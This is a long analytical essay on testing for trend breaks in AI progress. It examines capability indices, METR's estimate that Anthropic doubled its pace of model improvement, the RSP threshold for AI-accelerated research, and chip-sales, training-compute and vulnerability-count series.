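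On the first three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a jump in level and a slope two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the comparison supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its shape or exact size.

The winning trend benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning from non-reasoning models after seeing how well reasoning models did. A forecaster in June 2024, when the validation of the index begins, could not have known to draw a second trend line.

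WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. Epoch AI cautions that WeirdML's short record from before reasoning models limits the power of the test. The validation makes this limitation worse. WeirdML's first training set ends in January 2025, when reasoning models had already been out for four months, so no forecast had to cross the suspected break and the test never penalized a straight line for failing to predict it.

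The comparison was also much better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown. Epoch AI constrained all five smooth curves so that they couldn't bend downwards. If progress had gradually slowed, these curves would have been almost straight, and readers would naturally have concluded that nothing had changed. Only the line with a break and the separate lines could have shown a lower slope.

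*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted METR's data with two S-curves, which allow for a slowdown. One curve represents the base model's ability and the other represents the ability added by reasoning. In this fit, growth in base ability began to slow just after the first reasoning model came out. Growth in the ability added by reasoning would start to slow soon after the paper's publication in February 2026, and overall capability would then level off.

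The paper judged the curves by how well they fitted the data used to estimate them, because there were so few models. That fit is weak evidence about a future plateau. So far the index hasn't levelled off. The trend that Epoch AI fitted to models up to June 2026 reaches 165.3 points in early September, and Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. A slowdown since then could easily be too recent to detect.

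### Do the index and the time horizon share a fault?

The index and METR's time horizons both show faster progress from 2024. But if both measures began to favor the skills that new models were best at, they could show the same acceleration even if the pace of progress hadn't changed.

Of the 39 benchmarks listed in the appendix of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 22 came out in or after April 2024. Many of these test programming, mathematics or long tasks, which are strengths of reasoning models. The older benchmarks more often test general knowledge and reading. The index's formula accounts for differences in benchmark difficulty and slope by estimating both, but it can't account for new benchmarks that measure a different skill, because it gives each model only one capability.

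Suppose language skills improve by a constant 6 points a year and programming skills by a constant 18. An index that gives language three quarters of the weight and programming the rest rises by 9 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, the index rises by 15 points a year, an apparent acceleration of 67% that comes entirely from the choice of tests.

The units of the index also depend on the assumed S-curve. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same amount of progress as going from 73% to 88%. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the first step would count for about one and a half times as much as the second. The researchers tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve. They didn't report whether the break looked the same on that scale.

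For METR's time horizons, the possible fault comes from combining tasks that take a few seconds with longer software projects. A long task requires many correct steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 independent steps rises from 12% to 36%. Moving from short tasks to long ones could therefore make steady improvement look faster.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-3.5 has a horizon of 36 seconds and GPT-4 has a horizon of about five minutes. The best models had therefore moved beyond the shortest tasks by March 2023, a year before the suspected break, and their progress then slowed.

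The acceleration also appears in the average scores on METR's tasks, before they are converted to hours. The best score rose from 36% in March 2023 to 40% that November, and no model released before June 2024 beat 40%. By November 2025 the best score had reached 75%. All these models were tested on the same tasks, so a changing mix of tests can't explain the difference, though the tasks could still happen to suit the newer models.

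Companies could have produced a similar effect by training for popular benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Even if this gap is real and all of it arose after April 2024, it would explain only about a fifth of the increase in slope.

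The other two measures don't establish whether changing benchmarks caused the break. Epoch AI's mathematics index also shows an acceleration, but most of its component benchmarks came out after the suspected break. WeirdML is a single benchmark and shows no acceleration, as one would expect if changing benchmarks had caused the break in the other measures. But the low statistical power of the WeirdML test and the benchmark's restrictions on models could also explain this result.

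The agreement between the index and the time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI improved faster at programming and mathematics after early 2024, but much weaker evidence that it improved faster in general. Epoch AI similarly argues that answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so developers can train models on them directly, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

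A better test would divide the benchmarks by skill, keep each group fixed and look for a break in each one. If every group sped up, a change in the mix of benchmarks could not be the reason. The researchers dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and 95% of the resulting overall slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. That shows the average pace is fairly stable across different selections of benchmarks, but they didn't repeat the search for a break.

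A change in the mix of tests could just as easily create a false slowdown. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. If benchmark makers turn to this kind of work and models improve at it more slowly than at mathematics, the index will rise more slowly even if progress in each continues at its previous pace.

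## Anthropic's index and the test for a doubled pace

Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they used to and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing AI research. In November 2026 METR estimated the slope ratio, the new pace divided by the old, at 1.9 for Anthropic's own models. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the new pace could be well below or well above double the old one.

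### How Anthropic measures capability

The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises the method from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published with it. The AECI works like Epoch AI's index but also includes internal benchmarks.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's loss curve in November 2026 and proposed that AI companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve problems.

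Loss and AECI scores can give very different pictures of progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. An analyst who tracked only the loss of the three Sonnet models would have concluded that progress had stopped for eight months. Such an analyst could also miss a slowdown if loss kept falling while gains from reinforcement learning stopped.

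Companies can also shift their loss figures by changing how they train or how they format the test text. Kaplan therefore wants several measures, including overall capability and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The AECI is noisy over short periods. Claude 3.6 Sonnet came out four months after 3.5, and 3.7 came out four months after that. Scores rose at about 9 points a year over the first interval and about 20 over the second. Someone comparing only those three scores in February 2025 could have concluded that the pace had doubled, but METR now treats the period around those releases as a single steady trend.

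### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version in force since July 2026 as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

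Under this wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubled pace, before any measurement shows one. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate, so a slow year before the break shouldn't make a ratio of 2 easier to reach. It could if the baseline were an ordinary trend line, which averages slow and fast years together.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a rule that outsiders could check and that would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has three steps: measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a model breaks that trend. The rule uses the observed rate of progress rather than the rate a company expects. It would be a minimum, and any company could adopt a stricter one.

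A common rule would stop each company from choosing its own measure and baseline after seeing the results. Whoever writes the rule would still have to settle the same statistical questions, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much the answers can matter.

### A high point in April

Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had fitted a line to eight of its record-setting models, ending with Opus 4.6, and found a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, a level the line would have reached about five months later.

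Whether 5.8 points is more than noise depends on the scatter. If the eight models and the next one were evenly spaced, the 95% prediction interval would extend about 3.1 times the scatter on either side of the line. With the 1.2 points of scatter seen on Epoch AI's index, the interval would extend 3.7 points each way, and Mythos Preview would be clearly outside it. Mythos Preview would be inside if the scatter were above 1.9 points.

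Mythos Preview was probably better than the old trend predicted, but one high point is weak evidence about the slope. If the pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out, two months of faster progress would have added only 2.3 points. Adding 5.8 in that time would take a pace about 3.6 times the old one. A one-off gain explains the score at least as well as a doubled pace does. For the same reason, a very low score soon after a suspected slowdown is more likely to reflect a one-off setback than a sustained slowdown.

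An earlier break date makes the required speed-up smaller. The table shows the slope ratio for three possible dates, assuming that the two lines meet, that the old line is exactly right, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were both on it.

| Date of the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | 1.5 |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1.9 |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.6 |

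The same high score can therefore put the ratio well below or far above the threshold of 2. If the analyst also allows a jump in level at the last of these dates, the new slope can take any value, because only one model comes after the break.

Todd reached a similar conclusion in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought the most likely explanations were a fluke and an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was much larger. A larger model could raise the level of the trend once without changing its slope. Todd proposed testing whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

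#### Why the next model didn't count

Claude Opus 4.7, the next Claude model, came out shortly after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1.0 point above the historical trend, which Anthropic described as within the error bars. The result did not directly affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates the ratio from record-setting models and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview.

Including it would have lowered the ratio from 3.6 to 2.5, with the break at Opus 4.6 and both new models treated as coming two months later.

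There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, because the threshold is about how fast the best capabilities are improving, and a company can release a smaller, cheaper model without having slowed down. But the exclusion also biases the test. The old trend line would not reach Mythos Preview's score until September, five months after the model's release. Until then, a model exactly on the old trend could not set a record, so only results above the old line could enter the calculation. A modest new record could still lower the ratio, but a return to the old trend would not show up in the result.

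Distinguishing a one-off jump from a faster pace required scores from later models. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, Anthropic's best models should have stayed about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, they should have been about 13.6 points above it a year later. That difference is large compared with the likely scatter, but only Anthropic had all the scores.

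### METR's estimate

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to some of those scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

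METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the growth of AECI scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with their growth since then. The main estimate is a slope ratio of 1.9, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

The scores include models that Anthropic had not released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. If METR had used public release dates for the old models and internal dates for the new ones, the new models would have appeared too early on the chart. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference in dating equals almost five points, nearly as much as Mythos Preview's lead over the old line.

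The unreleased models also helped to answer the question Mythos Preview had left open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump with no change in pace could explain the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. An earlier system card, for a Claude Haiku model, had put the ratio at about 1.7.

There could have been both a jump and a faster pace. The forum user dprkay refit the data with both changes and got a ratio of 1.63, or 1.69 when the change of slope was delayed until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within two points of them, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less information than two new models would.

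#### What the interval leaves out

A ratio of 1, meaning no change, is far outside METR's interval. Judging by the interval's lower end, the estimate is more than four standard errors from no change, enough to pass even the stricter threshold for a break date found by searching. A halved pace would be harder to detect with the same data, at about two and a half standard errors from no change. That would be significant if the break date were chosen in advance, but not if it were found by searching.

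Those calculations treat the interval as if it covered all the uncertainty, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it doesn't account for the choice of models to include. It also doesn't reflect how much the answer depends on how the index converts benchmark results into points.

The ratio depends heavily on that conversion. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks implies a larger gain in ability if those tasks are far apart in difficulty than if they are close together. Ability estimates for the newest models depend most on those tasks, so the assumption affects the recent end of the trend more than the rest.

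Some other errors in the scale are harmless. Todd was told that Anthropic had originally set the scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its newer scores too high. Multiplying every difference between scores by the same factor changes both slopes by that factor, so their ratio stays the same.

The baseline is uncertain too. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. The slope on METR's chart since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading, so the earlier slope must be about 15. Kaplan's scores for the Sonnet models give a similar figure, 15 points a year from June 2024 to February 2025. But the slope over the last four months of that period was about 20. If those four months counted as the fastest sustained rate, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one would be only 1.4.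 Two scores are too few to establish a sustained rate, but the ratio clearly depends on how long a rate must last to count as sustained.

METR also used evidence other than the AECI to reach its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

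Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

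The redacted evidence may be strong, but it didn't make METR very certain. Its range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the confidence interval from the benchmark scores alone, which is sensible because that interval leaves out so much. Publishing the evidence might therefore do more to let others check the estimate than to narrow it.

### One company or the whole field

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The AECI may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the later measured improvement only corrects that error and the true ratio is probably below 1.9. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make comparing scores across companies misleading and give a reason to trust the trend for Anthropic's models alone.

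In a comment on METR's findings in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist argues that the faster trend of 2024 on Epoch AI's index reflected a speed-up at OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the field did not speed up fourfold.

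If that is right, an analyst who starts in March 2024 finds a slow baseline for Anthropic and a faster one for the leading models from all companies. The same recent progress then has a larger ratio to Anthropic's baseline than to the field's. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the companies' separate trends are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges.

Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend had already depended on the comparison group. Todd reported that it was ahead of trend on Anthropic's index, but that outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, roughly on trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at about 159.5 in early April. A reader commented that the figure of 161 was a conversion of Anthropic's AECI score. The two results therefore compared the same score with Anthropic's past models in one case and everyone's models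 in the other, and were not independent measurements.

A company that is behind can double its pace for a while by catching up, even if the best models improve no faster than before. But a company that gains 29 points a year while its competitors gain 15 closes the gap by 14 points a year, so it must soon take the lead. If its pace stays doubled after that, the field's pace must rise too. The ratio for all developers should then climb from 1.4 towards 1.9. If Anthropic was only catching up, its own ratio should fall instead.

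### Who has to prove it

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

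METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because no available test could distinguish 1.97 from 2. With errors like those in METR's AECI estimate, doing so would take about eight years of data after the break, even if the old trend were known exactly.

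METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra went further on 6 November, concluding from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that they had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

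METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it does not settle the disagreement over whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. The estimate of 1.9 slightly favors Anthropic's position, but if the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is still about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

The table applies the same standard to other estimates. Only the interval for METR's main analysis is published. The other intervals are based on an assumed error of the same size relative to the estimate.

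| Analysis | Slope ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Compared with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 | 0.9–1.6 | Below |
| All developers | 1.4 | 1.1–2.1 | Unsettled |
| dprkay's jump and new slope | 1.6 | 1.3–2.4 | Unsettled |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 | Unsettled |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.3–4.3 | Above |

The results range from one where Anthropic can rule out a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the data don't show any speedup, to one where the data establish a doubling. METR's alternatives mostly fit about equally well, so the choice between them can affect the result more than the errors in the scores do.

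When the evidence is unsettled, whether the threshold applies depends on which side has the burden of proof. If it applies only when the data show that the ratio is above 2, then with errors this large the estimate would have to be at least 2.5. The true ratio would have to be about 2.8 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the threshold instead applies unless the data show that the ratio is below 2, Anthropic would need an estimate below about 1.4 to avoid it, and would have an 80% chance of getting one only if the true ratio were about 1.15. An estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5 would therefore cross the threshold under the second rule but not under the first.

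The choice between the rules should depend on how bad each mistake would be. With a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2, treating the threshold as crossed is the better choice if missing a real doubling is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to accept for an early warning about AI research speeding itself up, but it would be harder to accept if crossing the threshold meant shutting down a company's research.

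The conclusion can also be right when the argument for it is inadequate. METR (2026) made this distinction when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic's case relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

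Anthropic didn't wait for the ratio to pass 2 in the data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through Anthropic's stock-market filings. The company first stated in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, it announced that it had done so. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not the performance of the models it already had. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

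Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy's wording allows this, and the decision doesn't have to wait years for a precise ratio. But it then depends on a forecast that outsiders can't test with the published scores.

A slowdown could now test that forecast. If Anthropic's pace fell from 29 points a year back to 15, with a new top model every two months and a scatter of 1.2 points, a test given the date of the change and the faster trend would reach 80% power in about four months, or six with twice the scatter. The real wait would be longer because the faster trend is uncertain. If the old slope was 15 points a year, METR's interval for the ratio corresponds to a faster trend of about 23 to 43.

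## Compute and counts of discoveries

An analyst can look for a break in AI progress without scoring any models, by tracking how many AI chips companies sell, how much compute they use for training, or how often people and AI systems make discoveries. Chip sales figures are available every quarter, and some software projects log hundreds of security flaws a year, so these series can be longer and more regular than any capability index. But many values are outsiders' estimates or late reports, and their errors can change over time.

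### Chip sales

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so the doubling time has roughly doubled, from 4.6 months to about 9.

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's revenue among chip types using the company's earnings commentary, then divides each type's revenue by an estimated price per chip. It then converts all the chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes similar estimates for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on company disclosures, analysts and press reports.

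Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% interval of 356,000 to 501,000. Each bound is about a quarter of a doubling from the estimate. For Google's TPU v5p in the same quarter, the upper bound is three times the lower bound. Errors limited to one period distort a trend the most. For example, Epoch AI found a bug in its Nvidia code that had used higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, which lowered the unit counts for only those years.

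The table's coverage also changes partway through. In the January 2026 version, AMD, Huawei and Amazon first appear in the first quarter of 2024, when they account for a quarter of the total. Between the end of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, sales grew 3.5-fold a year with those companies included and 2.4-fold a year without them. An analyst who fitted one continuous line across that date would therefore underestimate the slowdown. Starting the second line in 2024 avoids this.

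#### Does the slowdown pass a break test?

In its summary, Epoch AI compares growth in two periods but doesn't report a test for a break between them. It does report that a further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant.

The January table allows a rough test of the first slowdown. From the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, the scatter around a straight line was about 0.2 doublings. If the next ten quarters had the same scatter and grew 2.5-fold a year, the two slopes differ by about five standard errors. That is well above 2.95, the threshold when the date of the change is found by searching the data, though five quarters is a very short baseline.

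This assumes that each quarter's deviation from the trend is independent of the next. That is unlikely for chip sales, because companies that expand production usually keep the extra capacity. If the shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, the difference falls to about 1.6 standard errors. Sales almost certainly grew more slowly after 2023, but the data aren't enough to tell whether the underlying growth rate changed or 2023 was an unusually lucky year.

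The size of the slowdown also depends on the baseline. Nvidia's estimated sales rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, just before the surge. From the second quarter of 2022 to the end of 2023, they grew 3.4-fold a year. Against that baseline, the pace since 2024 is about a quarter slower, rather than half.

#### How soon would another slowdown show?

If growth halved again, a test on data with a scatter of 0.2 doublings would reach 80% power after three quarters, provided the analyst knew the old trend and the date of the break. This is no faster than in the earlier example of time horizons with quarterly releases. Chip sales have less scatter, but they also grow more slowly, so a halved pace produces a smaller gap each month. Sales figures also arrive late. Epoch AI's analysis, published on 29 October, used Nvidia's results only up to July.

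A change in growth could be detected faster if sales were steadier. From late 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's and Google's combined sales had a scatter of only 0.04 doublings, and at that level a single quarter would be enough to detect a change. But new generations of chips make growth uneven. Epoch AI suggests that the apparent further slowdown may be a lull before Nvidia begins to record sales of its Rubin chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled in one quarter of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

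Using the total stock of chips instead of quarterly sales makes the series smoother, but a change in growth takes longer to show up. If sales had long grown sixfold a year and then suddenly slowed to 2.5-fold, the total number of chips ever sold would still grow 3.9-fold in the first year, then 2.9-fold and 2.6-fold, so a sharp break would look like a gradual slowdown. The new doubling time of nine months also isn't comparable with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of about seven months, because the new figure is for sales and the earlier one is for total capacity.

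The choice of unit matters about as much. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the amount of AI-agent work the world's chips could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counted in doublings, capacity for agent work grew 60% faster. Switching from raw computing power to agent work halfway through a series would therefore show a large speed-up even if neither measure's growth rate had changed.

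A slowdown in world chip sales also does not have to slow compute growth at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. They can keep doing so only while their share of the world's chips keeps rising.

### Training compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) examined 123 notable systems and proposed two breaks in the growth of training compute. The doubling time fell from about 20 months to six around 2010, as deep learning took off. In late 2015 a separate group of large models appeared, using 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, but their compute doubled only about every ten months.

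The second break is mainly a jump in level. It also counts as a slowdown if the analyst fits the large models separately, because their line is less steep than the line before 2015, but a single line through all the models absorbs the jump into its slope. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a single growth rate for notable models since 2010, 4.1-fold a year, or a doubling about every six months.

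Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This means compute doubles every 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6. The interval looks narrow enough to detect a doubling time twice as long, which would mean growth of 2.2-fold a year. The interval would be reliable if the errors in the individual estimates were random, but AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders who use similar methods to estimate it can all be wrong in the same direction.

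On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

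A reply in that thread gives some idea of the size of the error. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, had guessed 3×10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. If a model used less than a third of that, his estimate was at least 1.6 doublings too high, equivalent to about eight months of growth at fivefold a year. Nesov points out that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶.

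#### Errors that grow

A constant overestimate leaves the slope unchanged, but a growing one does not. In logarithms, the estimated slope is the true slope plus the rate at which the error increases:

$$b_{\text{estimated}} = b_{\text{true}} + b_{\text{error}}$$

In the following invented example, true compute grows fivefold in 2024 and then 2.5-fold a year. Outsiders start with the correct value but assume the old trend continues.

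| Start of year | True compute (operations) | Outside estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.8×10²⁵ | 0.8×10²⁵ | None |
| 2025 | 4×10²⁵ | 4×10²⁵ | None |
| 2026 | 10×10²⁵ | 20×10²⁵ | 2 times |
| 2027 | 25×10²⁵ | 100×10²⁵ | 4 times |

The true pace falls by 43%, but the estimates grow fivefold every year and show no break. No statistical test could detect the slowdown from those estimates, however many models they covered. The same growing error could also create a false break. If true compute had grown 2.5-fold a year throughout and outsiders began overestimating it only in 2025, they would report a speed-up.

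Correcting only some of the estimates can also mislead. If the company discloses the true value for 2027 and the analyst leaves the 2026 estimate unchanged, compute appears to rise only 25% in a year, from 20×10²⁵ to 25×10²⁵, when it really grew 2.5-fold. After a disclosure, it is safest to revise earlier estimates made with the same method or leave them out.

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show whether the real error grew. Outsiders had already overestimated the training compute of at least one Claude model by early 2025, when the company told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model. A constant threefold overestimate would not affect the estimated growth rate, but one that rose from nothing to threefold over two years would make growth of 2.9-fold a year look fivefold.

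"Less than 10²⁶" is also a censored observation, like a time horizon recorded as "more than 16 hours". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the 2026 models were below this limit, which is consistent with no growth or with a large increase from a low start. The limit still constrains the pace of growth somewhat. If compute grew fivefold a year and was still below 10²⁶ in February 2026, it must have been below 2×10²⁵ when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a year earlier.

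Even perfect data on compute would not settle whether the rate of improvement in AI capabilities had changed. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reflects both compute and algorithms, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability showed no comparable speed-up.

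### Counting discoveries

In August 2026 METR collected public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a likely but uncertain one in mathematics, and no clear one in optimization. METR ran no formal test. Because AI agents collected and analyzed the data, it warns that mistakes probably remain.

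#### Testing a count

The simplest model of a count is the Poisson distribution, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a project that averages 100 discoveries a year will typically vary by about 10. Suppose there are *N*₁ events in a period of length *T*₁ and *N*₂ in a later period of length *T*₂. The ratio of the two rates, and the approximate standard error of its logarithm, are

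$$R = \frac{N_2/T_2}{N_1/T_1}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\ln R) = \sqrt{\varphi\left(\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_2}\right)}$$

Here *φ* is the variance divided by the mean, which is 1 for a Poisson count. Discoveries often come in clusters, because one audit of a program may find ten flaws in a week. The count then varies more than the Poisson model allows, which is called overdispersion. If the discoveries come in independent batches of equal size, *φ* is the batch size. Otherwise an analyst can estimate *φ* from the variation in counts before the suspected break.

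The table applies the formula to METR's counts of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. cURL is a program for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library. The intervals assume *φ* = 1, and the last column gives the value of *φ* at which the rise would stop being significant at the 5% level.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Rate ratio (95% interval) | *φ* needed to lose significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
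| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 (4.0–17) | 8 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 (4.6–26) | 8 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 (2.3–3.3) | 35 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 170 |

For cURL, a *φ* of 8 would mean that nearly all the flaws of 2025 came from one batch. That seems unlikely, so even this small series is good evidence of a rise. Microsoft's count is large enough that it would still be evidence of a rise under almost any plausible clustering.

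The same formula gives the number of events needed to detect a smaller change. With equal periods before and after the break, detecting a doubled rate with 80% power takes about 25 events before and 49 after. Detecting a halved rate takes about 49 before and 25 after, so from the same starting rate, a halving takes about twice as long to detect as a doubling. Overdispersion multiplies all these numbers by *φ*. At Microsoft's 2025 rate, 25 vulnerabilities accumulate in about a week, but a real test would have to allow for Microsoft publishing most of its fixes once a month.

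A significant rise in a count may still not mean more useful discoveries. Low-severity flaws made up 7 of the 9 flaws counted in cURL in 2025 and 22 of the 36 in 2026, so trivial reports don't explain that rise. Across METR's sources, though, the more severe categories generally grew less. Counts also depend on effort. METR suggests people may simply be spending far more money searching for vulnerabilities, in which case the count could fall when spending falls, even if models keep improving.

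#### Reporting delay

The latest months of a count are often incomplete. Suppose researchers make 100 discoveries every month, and 40% become public in the month of discovery, 70% within one more month, 90% within two and all of them within three. If the analyst dates each discovery by when it was made, the counts for the last four months will fall from 100 to 90, 70 and 40, even though the rate of discovery hasn't changed.

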